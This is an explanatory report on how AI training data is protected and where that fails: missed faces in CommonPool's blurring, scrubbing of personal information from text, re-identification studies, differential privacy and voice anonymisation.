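Two years after the release, Hong and colleagues tested the blurring from the outside. In April 2025 they downloaded a random thousandth of CommonPool, about 12.8 million images with their captions, and left the script on its default settings. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 of these images and picked out the 1,445 in which it found a face and SCRFD had found none. Then they looked at each one. The pictures showed:

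- human faces in 854 cases
- drawings or cartoons in 357
- no face at all in 234

The 854 images are 0.85% of the sample, which corresponds to about 109 million images in the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues estimate a range of 100 to 119 million. Over a fifth of the links no longer worked by then, so a new user would receive perhaps 86 million of these images, but people who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have the others.

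The estimate is a lower bound because the audit would not have caught faces that both detectors missed, and the curators' test showed that Rekognition also overlooks faces. Hong and colleagues also left out images in which SCRFD had found only some of the faces. Rekognition counted more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 images, roughly twice the number they inspected. This exclusion probably explains much of the gap between the audit's 0.85% and the 1.5% from the curators' test, which counted a group photograph as a failure if any face was missed.

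Most of the missed faces were small, with bounding boxes under 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20). This is consistent with the curators' decision to shrink the images before detection. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a face this small may be hard to identify by itself, but they also found many high-quality face images among those missed.

A small face matters more if the picture or its caption identifies the person in some other way. Of the 854 images, 155 came with a location and 52 with a name. Some were screenshots showing a small profile picture next to its owner's full name. Another 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Scaling up these counts gives estimates of nearly 7 million images with an unblurred face and a name, and about 6 million with an unblurred young child. Each estimate is based on about 50 pictures, so either could be wrong by a quarter or more.

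Hong and colleagues also searched for images whose text gave a person's full name along with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. They found 142, of which 139 showed faces. SCRFD had marked faces in only 119 of these, so the script would leave about one in seven untouched. In the other 119, it would hide the person's face, but their name and the sensitive detail would still be in the caption.

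SCRFD may also miss faces from some demographic groups more often than others. Hong and colleagues compared 400 faces it had missed with 400 it had found. The missed faces were smaller and darker on average, and Rekognition's age estimates for them were lower. The researchers consider those estimates unreliable, and the darkness may simply reflect poor lighting, but other studies have found that detectors often work less well on darker skin. The curators had checked for such bias using FairFace, a set of face pictures labelled by demographic group, and SCRFD had found the central face in every one. However, central faces are easy to detect, and any difference between groups would be more likely to appear among small, dim faces.

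### Why the Swiss allowance does not carry over

CommonPool's error rate is within the 1% that Switzerland's highest court tolerated for Street View if it is 0.85%, but not if it is 1.5%. Both figures are low mainly because only about 16% of CommonPool's images show a clear face. In the curators' 2023 test, SCRFD, a free detector run on shrunken images, missed a face in 9.5% of the images with a clear face. That is close to the 11% of faces that Google's software missed in 2009, although the first figure counts images and the second counts faces.

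The court accepted the 1% error rate because Google would correct the remaining errors free of charge on request and had to advertise that right, not because it considered the errors harmless. That arrangement relies on people seeing the pictures, as Street View users do when they come across their own face or a friend's and report it. Hardly anyone browses CommonPool, so a missed face can stay in it unnoticed for years. If someone did report one and the curators added the missing box to the table, the correction would reach only people who downloaded the dataset afterwards.

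The court also considered most of Street View's infringements minor, but pictures on the web are often about the people in them, and a caption may name them. A 1% allowance permitted about 200,000 faulty pictures in Switzerland in 2009, but it would permit 128 million in CommonPool.

Checking every image by hand was feasible in Switzerland but would be very expensive here. At five seconds a picture, it would take nearly 10,000 people a year. The curators could still have done much better by running a second detector and checking only the images in which it found a face and SCRFD found none, which about 140 people could have done in a year. They could also have blurred whatever either detector marked, with no human checks. In Hong's sample, this would have hidden the faces in all 854 images but also blurred parts of 591 drawings and other false alarms.

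Hong and colleagues conclude that data-protection law still applies to CommonPool despite the blurring. A strong blur may stop a particular picture from identifying anyone, but a dataset with 100 million missed faces still contains personal data. They add that a partial attempt at blurring could count against a developer, because it shows the developer knew about the risk. The Argentine judges in the policeman's case reasoned in much the same way.

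### What models learn from blurred pictures

Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on CommonPool with its faces blurred could still classify people by race and gender at rates well above chance. They suggested that the models may pick up clues outside the face, or that the blurring may have missed enough faces for the models to learn from.

The audit makes the second explanation more plausible. Even if only a small share of CommonPool's faces stayed clear, that is at least 100 million images, about 70 times as many as in ImageNet, which researchers used to train many earlier image-recognition systems. Oh and colleagues' results with hidden heads make the first explanation plausible too. A blur may also leave a clue inside the box, because averaging colours tends to preserve skin tone.

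Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same model on three versions of the dataset: one with the existing blurring, one that also blurs the faces a better detector finds, and one with people's whole bodies removed. If classification became much worse with the second version, the model would have been relying on the missed faces. If it became much worse only with the third, the model would have been relying on other parts of the body.

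Classifying a person's race does not identify them, so this finding is not evidence that CommonPool models can recognise individuals. It matters more to the people whose pictures a model later classifies than to the people in the training pictures. Developers cannot rely on blurring faces in the training pictures to keep a model from inferring a sensitive characteristic.

### What blurring costs in accuracy

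Developers are more likely to leave blurring on if it does little damage to their models. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) measured the damage for software that names the main object in a picture, using the ImageNet challenge set of 1.43 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Only three categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but 17% of the pictures contain a face. Many of these people just happen to be in the picture, walking a dog or holding a beer.

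The researchers took more care in finding faces than CommonPool's curators could. They ran Rekognition and then paid online workers to correct its boxes, which gave them 562,626 faces. To see how much the workers helped, the researchers examined 20 categories they expected to be difficult, such as volleyball, where pictures often show crowds, and gorilla, whose faces resemble human ones. In these categories, the workers cut missed faces from 2.15 to 0.95 per 50 pictures and false alarms from 5.5 to 1.25.

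Yang and colleagues then trained 15 kinds of neural network on the clear pictures and again on the blurred ones. Gadre and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models that learn to match pictures to captions, using a set the size of the competition's 128-million-image pool and two ways of selecting the pictures. The table shows how often the models named an ImageNet picture correctly.

| Test | Clear faces | Blurred faces |
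|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, first guess | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, any of five guesses | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gadre and colleagues, English captions that match the picture closely | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Gadre and colleagues, the 30% of pictures that best match their captions | 28.7% | 28.2% |

The losses in accuracy are small. Yang's networks had a first-guess accuracy of 69.1% when faces were covered with a grey block, which removes everything inside the box. This was only slightly lower than with blurring, so developers could get stronger protection than a blur with little further loss of accuracy. The largest drop in the table, from 20.9% to 19.6%, is a relative loss of about 6%, so the curators' word "negligible" is a little generous. Averaged over all the competition's tests, however, the loss was only 0.3 percentage points with either selection method.

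Blurring reduced accuracy more than average for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. When the networks had five guesses, their accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points on harmonicas, 8.7 on masks and 6.0 on snorkels. The loss also grew with the blurred area, from 0.3 points when less than 1% of the picture was blurred to 4.0 when 8% or more was.

Some changes in accuracy had little to do with faces. First-guess accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies. The two breeds look so alike that the networks were choosing almost arbitrarily between them, and the difference vanished when the networks had five guesses.

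Yang and colleagues blurred faces in the test pictures as well as the training pictures, whereas a product in use would process clear faces. Their other experiments partly address this concern. They took networks trained on blurred pictures and trained them further on a smaller set for a new task, such as finding objects or recognising scenes. These networks did about as well as those first trained on clear pictures, and they were just as good at locating people.

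The results were less clear for spotting features such as smiles and glasses in 5,000 celebrity portraits, a task that depends on faces. Pretraining on blurred pictures lowered one network's score from 55.5 to 50.7 and raised another's from 42.8 to 50.9. Yang and colleagues considered the blurred versions competitive overall, but variation this large could hide a moderate loss in performance.

None of these models has to produce a face. Gadre and colleagues warned that blurring may do more damage to generative models, especially those that need to output faces, but they did not test such models. The worry makes sense because an image generator learns to make pictures that resemble its training data, so if every face in that data is blurred, it will tend to produce blurred faces.

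Developers of image generators therefore have the strongest reason to turn CommonPool's blurring off. But researchers have extracted near-copies of training pictures from these models, so the default may protect people least where the risk of memorisation is greatest. A developer might be able to train first on blurred pictures and then on a smaller set of clear portraits of people who have agreed. Yang's experiments with further training suggest that this could work for recognition, but they did not include generation.

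Yang and colleagues recommended that curators blur faces as a standard step. Their main concern was that people might mistake blurring for a guarantee of privacy.

### Street imagery as training data

Companies also train AI on the street pictures they collect for their maps. Google has done so for years, according to Engadget's *Apple will use its Street View Maps photos to train AI models*, which mentions a 2017 project by two Google researchers. An older version of Google's Street View policy described blurring only as a protection for pictures published on Google Maps. The current policy adds the training of generative models.

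Apple announced a similar change in March 2025. Its cars photograph streets for Look Around, and it publishes a page listing the areas they will visit. 9to5Mac's *Apple Maps Look Around cars will now also take photos* (2025) reported that Apple had stated on that page that it would also use the pictures to train generative models like those behind Image Playground, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects from photographs.

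Apple says it uses blurred pictures to train AI. AppleInsider's *Look Around in Apple Maps imagery will be used* quotes Apple's original wording, which covered only pictures "collected during surveys conducted beginning in March 2025". People photographed earlier could infer that Apple would not train on their pictures. Apple's 2026 notice drops the date and refers to blurred imagery "collected during surveys". Apple may only have tidied up the text, but the new wording no longer excludes the older pictures.

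Apple's notice gives people more information than they would get about a web-scraped corpus. In 2026 a resident of Madrid could read on one page that Apple's cars would be in the region until 6 August, that staff with camera backpacks would cover some pedestrian streets until 1 July, and that the company might train models on the images. People can also ask Apple to blur a face, a number plate or their own house, but the page offers no separate way to keep a picture on the map and out of the training data.

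Street imagery has other advantages over CommonPool as training material. The company blurs the pictures itself before using them to train generative models, so the blurring does not depend on a download script that lets users turn it off. Street pictures do not come with captions naming the passers-by, and the company can run a better detector over the whole collection at any time.

Even a good detector misses many faces in a collection this large. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model* reports that Street View has 280 billion images. Mapillary reported that its own detector missed one face in 1,000. If Google's software now did as well, and the images contained faces as often as those in Google's 2009 test, about 15 million identifiable faces would remain. This estimate is rough because Google publishes no current error rate and the mix of pictures has surely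 changed.

Google promises its extra filter, which can remove whole people and vehicles, only for pictures it uses as prompts. It is testing a tool that lets businesses generate images based on real places in the United States. In Google's example, a film studio asks for a spaceship hovering in front of the Washington Square Arch in New York. A man crossing Washington Square might therefore be removed from the picture behind the spaceship but remain, with a blurred face, in the pictures used to train the model.

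Google may have good reasons for the difference. A picture used as a prompt shapes the result directly, so anyone in it could reappear, whereas one training picture among billions usually has little effect on the model. A model trained only on pictures of empty streets might also be worse at generating ordinary ones. But models sometimes memorise individual pictures, and blurring a face does not hide the person's coat, walking stick or front door.

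## Removing personal information from text, documents and metadata

Blurring a face does not hide a name in the caption, and most of the material that language models learn from contains no faces. Developers scrub text with software that finds names, numbers and other identifiers and deletes or masks them. Like face detectors, this software misses some of its targets. Removing names can also make a text lose its meaning, a problem that barely arises when blurring faces.

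### How scrubbing works

The tool that needs the least computing power is a pattern, a description of what an identifier looks like. An e-mail address is a string of permitted characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Patterns are fast enough to run over an entire corpus, but they also match text that only looks like an identifier. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran a set of patterns over the Pile, a public corpus of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and checked a sample of the matches by hand. They had already added rules to reject placeholders such as 123-456-7890, area codes that do not exist, and numbers near words like "ISBN".

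| Identifier | Matches in the Pile | Estimated genuine ones | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.3 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same, written with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Roughly four out of five strings flagged as phone numbers were something else. One was 2147483647, the largest value a common integer type can hold, which has ten digits and begins with 214, a Dallas area code. Subramani and colleagues measured only precision, because measuring recall would have meant reading large amounts of the corpus to find what the patterns had missed.

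Names follow no fixed pattern, so finding them takes a tagger, a small language model that labels each word as part of a name, a place, an organisation or none of these. It uses the surrounding words to tell that "May" is a person in "May phoned her sister" and a month in "the shop closes in May". Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, cite a test on hospital records in which a modern tagger found 97% of names but 80% of care unit numbers. In another test they cite, taggers found between 84% and 93% of identifiers after training on similar documents, and 77% without that training. These rates are comparable to that of Google's software, which blurred 89% of identifiable faces in 2009.

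Taggers are also slow. Microsoft's Presidio, a free tool that combines pattern matching with a tagger, does slightly better than pattern matching alone, but Subramani and colleagues consider it infeasible for corpora as large as the Pile.

Once the software has found an identifier, the curator chooses what to replace it with. A blank removes the most information. A label such as "name" or "city" keeps the sentence readable. Some curators give each person the same code throughout, which preserves who did what but also lets a reader collect everything the corpus contains about one person. Curators can also drop the whole document, which makes sense for a scanned passport.

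### Why names are harder than faces

A face detector can find a face without identifying the person. In Yang's ImageNet experiment, blurring every face reduced the networks' accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Masking every name in a text would do far more damage. A biography or a history of the French Revolution would become almost useless, and a model trained on such texts would not learn who the people in them were.

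A careful scrubber would therefore mask private people and leave public figures and fictional characters alone, but a name often doesn't show which kind of person it belongs to. When Hong and colleagues searched the text in their sample of CommonPool for people's names, they had to discard cartoon characters such as Peter Pan, historical figures such as George Washington, and clothing brands by hand. They also counted about 113,000 image-caption pairs that mentioned celebrities, out of 12.8 million in the sample. A list of famous names to leave unmasked does not solve the problem, because private people can have the same names. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a sentence about an Ohio resident called Jim Carrey who was convicted of embezzlement, and software that left the actor's name unmasked would reveal this man's name too.

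Taggers also remove words that identify nobody. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, found that Microsoft's commercial Azure service often deletes "patient", that Presidio sometimes deletes "today", and that a third tool may delete "I". Tools built on large language models made fewer such mistakes and were better at catching identifiers written in unusual ways. But their performance depends heavily on the model and the instructions, and running one over a whole corpus would cost much more than running a tagger.

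Most builders of open corpora avoid the problem by leaving names in. Six recent projects document what they remove: the multilingual models *Apertus* (2025), *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) and *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the Hindi and English *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), and the text collections *The German Commons* (2025) and *Common Corpus* (2025).

| Project | What it removes | What it puts in its place |
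|---|---|---|
| *Apertus* | E-mail and IP addresses, bank account numbers | A marker for the type of identifier |
| *Lucie* | E-mail and IP addresses | Random addresses |
| *The German Commons* | E-mail and IP addresses, phone, card and bank account numbers, web addresses | Generic text |
| *Common Corpus* | E-mail and IP addresses, phone and bank account numbers, web addresses | Invented but realistic values |
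| *Bielik* | Polish national ID numbers, phone numbers, e-mail and web addresses | Not specified |
| *PARAM-1* | Names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers | Not specified |

Only PARAM-1 lists names and postal addresses among the information removed. In the other five, a page stating that a named woman on a named street has diabetes could go into training unchanged, provided it contained no phone number or email address.

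*Common Corpus* uses invented values instead of markers because markers change how text looks, and a model that has never seen a normal phone number may handle real ones badly. As with the invented faces that Google's inventors proposed, the drawback is that anyone checking the corpus can't tell a replaced number from one the software missed. A random phone number may also belong to a real person.

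All six projects publish their methods. Companies that sell the most widely used models often do not disclose even what they train on, so outsiders know much less about how they remove personal information from it.

### Résumés, passports and coordinates in CommonPool

Some of the most sensitive text in a web corpus is inside images, where software that scrubs captions cannot remove it. CommonPool's download script blurs faces but not text, so the name and number on a pictured identity card would still be legible after the portrait was blurred.

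Hong and colleagues looked for such pictures in the same sample, one thousandth of the dataset. They used software to read the text in each image, then ran Presidio on that text and the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. It also flagged government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and 2,800 images. Many of these were false alarms, because the tool often mistook random strings of digits or letters for identity numbers or bank accounts. The researchers therefore used Presidio only to find candidates and inspected the images themselves.

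The CommonPool dataset contained images of credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and American social security numbers. One social security number was on a military document posted by a social media account in the person's own name. CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the post would not have removed the document from the dataset. Another image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Pictures like this often came from news stories and blogs. The parents may have agreed to publication there, but nobody had asked them about training AI.

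The researchers counted résumés more systematically. A keyword search produced 3,634 images that they could still download, and 805 remained after they removed the illegible and obviously fake ones. They then searched for each person online, accepting a match only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a middle name, university and graduation year. They matched 168. Scaled up to the whole dataset, this gives between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of real, traceable people, allowing for sampling error.

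The true total is probably higher. Many of the other 637 people may have had no public profile, and the keyword search will have missed some résumés. If all 805 résumés were genuine, the dataset would contain about 800,000.

Of the 168 résumés, 112 gave a physical address. Many had a photograph and a date of birth, and some had a passport or driving licence number. Some also gave details about people who had not applied for any job, such as the phone numbers of referees or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Over two-thirds of the images came from servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, and 20 of the résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

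Photographs also carry metadata, hidden fields in which a camera records the date, its settings and sometimes its position. About 102,000 images in the sample had a field for GPS data. The download had garbled the contents, so the researchers extracted them again for 5,000 of the images and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with coordinates also had somebody's full name in another field. At these rates, the full dataset would link to around 29 million downloadable images with exact coordinates, and perhaps 1.7 million with coordinates and a name, though the second estimate is based on only about 85 images.

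People often don't know that their camera stores its position. Someone who posts a photo taken in their kitchen may be publishing their home address. This is the simplest leak to fix, because the coordinates are always in the same labelled field and a program can delete that field without having to detect personal information first. CommonPool's download tool instead extracts and saves the metadata from every picture, so a developer who follows the instructions gets a blurred face together with the location where the photo was taken.

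### A paragraph with the names removed

Suppose that scrubbing software worked perfectly and masked every personal name, place name and phone number in this invented notice from a local newsletter:

> XXXX retired last June after 31 years as the only vet on XXXX. She was also the first woman to command the island's lifeboat, and she still keeps bees behind the old customs house. Her son XXXX, who lost a leg in the ferry accident, now runs the practice with his husband. If you want the vaccine fridge, ring XXXX.

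The notice still identifies one woman. Suppose the country has 90 inhabited islands, 30 of them have a lifeboat, and 12 of those have exactly one vet. Probably only one of the 12 vets retired last June. The lifeboat detail alone is enough, because a regional newspaper probably reported the first woman in the job, with her name and photograph. Anyone who had visited could confirm the match from the bees and the customs house.

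Identifying the mother also identifies her son, who may never have seen the newsletter. The reader then knows that he has lost a leg and is married to a man, and both facts count as sensitive under European law.

No pattern or tagger would mask "only vet", "first woman" or "lost a leg", since they are ordinary words. To hide the family, an editor would have to cut the job, the lifeboat, the accident and the date, which would leave little more than the retirement and the offer of a fridge. Identification doesn't always need such unusual facts. Gender, date of birth and postal code together single out between 63% and 87% of Americans, according to research that Lukas and colleagues cite.

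### Identifying people from scrubbed text

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information remains in text after identifiers are removed. The test assumed that someone knew three facts about a person and searched a scrubbed collection for that person's record. The patient records were invented cases from American medical licensing exams. After Azure removed the identifiers, the search still found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 92% for the original text. The records it found still contained 74% of the original information.

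The 74% sounds worse than it is because it includes facts such as a normal blood pressure. But the same method gave a score of 85% on unscrubbed text, so the scrubbing achieved little. Correct matches fell further, to 54%, when a language model repeatedly guessed at a person's traits and rewrote the text so that its own guesses would fail.

Skilled investigators could always do this kind of matching, but it took them hours. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well language models infer personal traits from what people write, and it found that anonymising the text did not prevent this. The subject has had little attention since. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI privacy involves more than memorisation, reports that inference of this kind accounts for only 5.8% of published work.

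Language models can now work out a person's name from their traits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, usernames and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

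Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide, so the average anonymous user is probably much harder to find. In a more difficult test, the researchers tried to match pairs of accounts belonging to the same Reddit users in different film communities. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the software found only 2.8% of the pairs, but older methods found none.

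Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews that had been deliberately anonymised. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The researchers tried the agent on 33 in which the scientists discussed past research, and judged that it had correctly identified nine of the scientists. They could not fully verify this because nobody has published the scientists' names.

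In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited two well-known failures of anonymisation, including AOL's 2006 release of its users' search histories without their names. They chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, excluding any in which users had searched for themselves. An AI agent traced ten of these to specific people, and the researchers confirmed the matches from public records. Because the 40 were promising cases, the result does not mean that a quarter of all AOL users are traceable. It is still serious, because a search history can reveal an illness, a debt or a divorce.

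The other failure involved film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Ko and colleagues took a few of one user's ratings, slightly altered some of the scores and dates, and asked an agent to pick that user out of 1,000. Given only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time. A specialised method that researchers designed in 2008 was right 56.0% of the time. With eight ratings, both models were right at least 97% of the time.

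Redaction that works against one model may fail against a later one. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports tests on 53 interview transcripts that Presidio had scrubbed. Agents identified 26 of the speakers using GPT-5.1, 27 using Gemini 3 Flash, and 40 using GPT-5.4 mini. When stronger models arrive, a curator who has published a scrubbed corpus cannot re-scrub the copies other people already have.

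Rewording a text may not do much to hide who wrote it either. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines services that pass people's questions to a chatbot without revealing who asked them. The researchers rewrote the questions to disguise who had written them, and could still largely attribute them to the right people.

These results matter less for public web pages than for private material. The newsletter in the invented example would still be online, names included, so someone curious about the vet could search the web for it even if the corpus were scrubbed. Scrubbing protects people more when the original is not public, as with chat logs, interviews or medical notes, or when a website has since taken the page down.

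### Whether models repeat what they read

For public text, the better argument for scrubbing is that it stops a model from reproducing personal details word for word. Subramani and colleagues tested for this in Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. They prompted each model with the text that came just before each of 483 genuine identifiers in the corpus. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly, including about a fifth of the e-mail addresses, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%.

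Lukas and colleagues further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which describe real people in detail. They trained one version without protection, one on judgments with 21 kinds of identifier masked, and one with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model. The table gives the results for the second-largest GPT-2.

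| Test | No protection | Scrubbing | Differential privacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details recovered from the model | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Missing detail picked correctly from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Telling whether a text was in the training data (0.5 is guessing) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

Scrubbing nearly eliminated verbatim leakage in this test. However, the zeros somewhat overstate how well it worked, because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to scrub the text and to look for leaks. If the taggers missed an unusual surname, it stayed in the training data, and the researchers would not have noticed if the model produced it. They acknowledge that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage.

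The last row gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Scrubbing raised it from 9 to 16. Part of the increase reflects the missing words, since the unprotected model scored 14 when the researchers masked the personal details in its output too.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that models memorise as much as such tests suggest. If a page mentions Anna Schmidt and her employer's website, a model can guess her work e-mail address without ever having seen it. In tests on multilingual models in 32 languages, the largest model completed about 1% of e-mail addresses correctly. On average, about 90% of each correct address overlapped with the text the researchers supplied, compared with 50% for the addresses it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed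 by only a digit or two. When the researchers left out cases with such clues, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

Subramani's test had no control of this kind, so some of the 13.6% may be good guesses. The two studies also used different models and languages, which could explain part of the gap. If Luo and colleagues are right, models leak less than people fear, but scrubbing addresses also achieves less. A model can still work out Anna Schmidt's address from her name and employer, and it makes little difference to her whether the model memorized the address or guessed it.

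Removing some people's details can also expose other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text to which they had added real e-mail addresses, each once. They prompted the model 25,000 times, deleted the addresses it produced from the data and trained again. The new model produced addresses that the first had not. It took four rounds of deletion before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. Retraining without any deletions exposed fewer new addresses, so chance alone does not explain the effect.

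The model had already been close to reproducing the newly exposed addresses, perhaps partly because a model learns an address more easily when it is also trained on similar ones. In a related experiment, the researchers removed text containing similar names, and nearly all of the 177 addresses they were studying stopped appearing.

A scrubber that removes most addresses should still make the ones it misses safer on average. Borkar and colleagues extracted 283 addresses from a model trained on all of their addresses, compared with 57 from a model trained on half of them. The presence of other addresses also made the existing ones up to about 7.5 times easier to extract. But a developer who deletes only the addresses that have already leaked may expose someone else's.

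### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does not depend on recognising personal information. During training, the developer limits how far any one record can shift the model's settings and adds random noise to hide what remains. The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For any set of outcomes O, the training procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

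where δ is a very small allowance for failure and ε is the privacy budget. A small ε means that the finished model would have been almost as likely without your record, so nobody can learn much about you from it. At ε = 3, your record can make an outcome at most about 20 times likelier, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, the value Lukas and colleagues used, the limit is nearly 3,000, which is a weak promise. The measured protection was much better than that, since attackers did no better than guessing at which texts the model had seen.

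Differential privacy can make language models less accurate. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a small Llama model trained further with and without it. At ε = 8, accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 90% to 77%. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 80% to 48%, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. Xin and colleagues used differential privacy to produce artificial medical notes and found that a model answered exam questions slightly better without any notes than with the artificial ones.

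Researchers have also used differential privacy to train a whole model from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the largest such model with publicly released weights at the time. The model's developers detected no memorisation in their tests, but it was less useful than a model trained without differential privacy.

Differential privacy protects individual records, and one person can appear in many of them. If ten colleagues forward an e-mail saying that Jane Doe has cancer, the guarantee hides whether any one of them contributed it but may not hide her diagnosis. At ε = 3, the ten copies together can change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e^30, or about ten trillion, which is effectively no limit. A tagger that recognises her name can remove it from all ten copies, so Lukas and colleagues recommend that developers keep scrubbing even when they train with differential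 privacy.

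## Hiding the speaker in voice recordings

Masking the names in a transcript doesn't change the recording, and a voice can identify someone even if they never say their name. Blurring has no direct equivalent for voices. Software can cover a face without changing the rest of the picture because the face occupies only a small part of it, whereas a voice runs through the whole recording and is mixed with the words.

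Listeners and software recognise speakers by several features at once, including pitch, rhythm, accent and timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note. Muffling a recording enough to hide all of these would also hide the words. AI models need to learn the same features, because transcription software has to handle many accents and software that reads text aloud needs natural pitch and rhythm. If a developer gave everyone in a corpus the same neutral accent, a model trained on it would probably transcribe accented speech less accurately.

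The words may also identify the speaker, as they did in the notice about the island vet, so a developer would have to remove the identifying details from the transcript and cut the matching audio. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) add in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* that background noise, such as announcements at a railway station, can reveal where the speaker was.

### How software replaces a voice

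Speaker anonymisation changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words and, ideally, the emotion. Most systems make the recording sound like somebody else, known as a pseudo-speaker. One system that Tomashenko and colleagues describe works in three steps:

1. **Separate.** Software extracts the speech sounds, the pitch over time, and 512 numbers that summarise the speaker's voice.
2. **Replace.** It compares those numbers with the ones for a pool of other speakers, takes the 200 least similar, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
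3. **Resynthesise.** A neural network generates new speech from the original sounds, the original pitch and the averaged voice.

The separation is never quite complete. The description of the speech sounds keeps traces of the speaker, and this system also reuses the speaker's pitch. Some systems reduce the traces by converting each moment of speech into one of a limited set of codes, which can hold less personal detail. Others transcribe the recording and have a synthetic voice read the text, which keeps only the words.

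Some systems replace a speaker's voice with an average of 100 voices, which belongs to nobody, but others use the voice of one real person. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, regards this second method as impersonation, because it hides one speaker by making another appear to say their words. He also thinks synthetic speech is now natural enough to deceive listeners. Someone checking a corpus by ear may therefore be unable to tell which voices the curator has replaced, and invented faces have the same drawback.

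### The equal error rate

Researchers measure how well anonymisation protects speakers by playing an attacker who has a recording of a known person and tries to find anonymised recordings of the same person. Speaker-matching software scores how similar two recordings are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. As with face detection, a stricter threshold means fewer false matches but more misses. At one threshold, the share of different-speaker pairs wrongly matched equals the share of same-speaker pairs missed. That share is the equal error rate (EER).

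Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 20,000 pairs from different speakers, roughly the proportions in the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge.

| EER | True matches found | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 20% | 800 | 4,000 | 17% |
| 40% | 600 | 8,000 | 7% |
| 50% | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |

At a 50% error rate, only one match in 21 is right. Same-speaker pairs make up the same share of the whole set, so the attacker would do as well by tossing a coin for each pair. At 5%, the software finds nearly all the true pairs and rules out 19,000 of the 20,000 false ones, leaving a list short enough to check by other means. Unprotected speech scored 4.6% in the 2024 challenge, so an anonymisation system that scores 5% gives almost no protection.

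An EER above 50% does not add protection, because an attacker can reverse the answers of software that is wrong more often than right. *Beyond EER* (2026) reports such rates in one kind of test and suggests that anonymisation had made the voices so similar that the software confused them.

### The 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge

Speech researchers have run a competition called the VoicePrivacy Challenge since 2020. In 2024, 13 teams entered 36 systems. The organisers tested privacy on English audiobooks read by 40 people, and how well the systems preserved emotion on conversations between ten actors. They assumed that the attacker has several clear recordings of each person sought and a copy of the anonymisation software. The attacker runs about 360 hours of other people's speech through that software and uses the result to train software to match voices.

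The table shows four of the systems. Word errors are the mistakes a transcription program made. The last column shows how often another program recognised the speaker's emotion from four options, where guessing would score 25%.

| System | EER | Word errors | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recordings) | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| T9, blends several speakers' voices | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
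| T10-2, re-encodes speech and preserves emotion | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| T8-5, picks one of two methods at random | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
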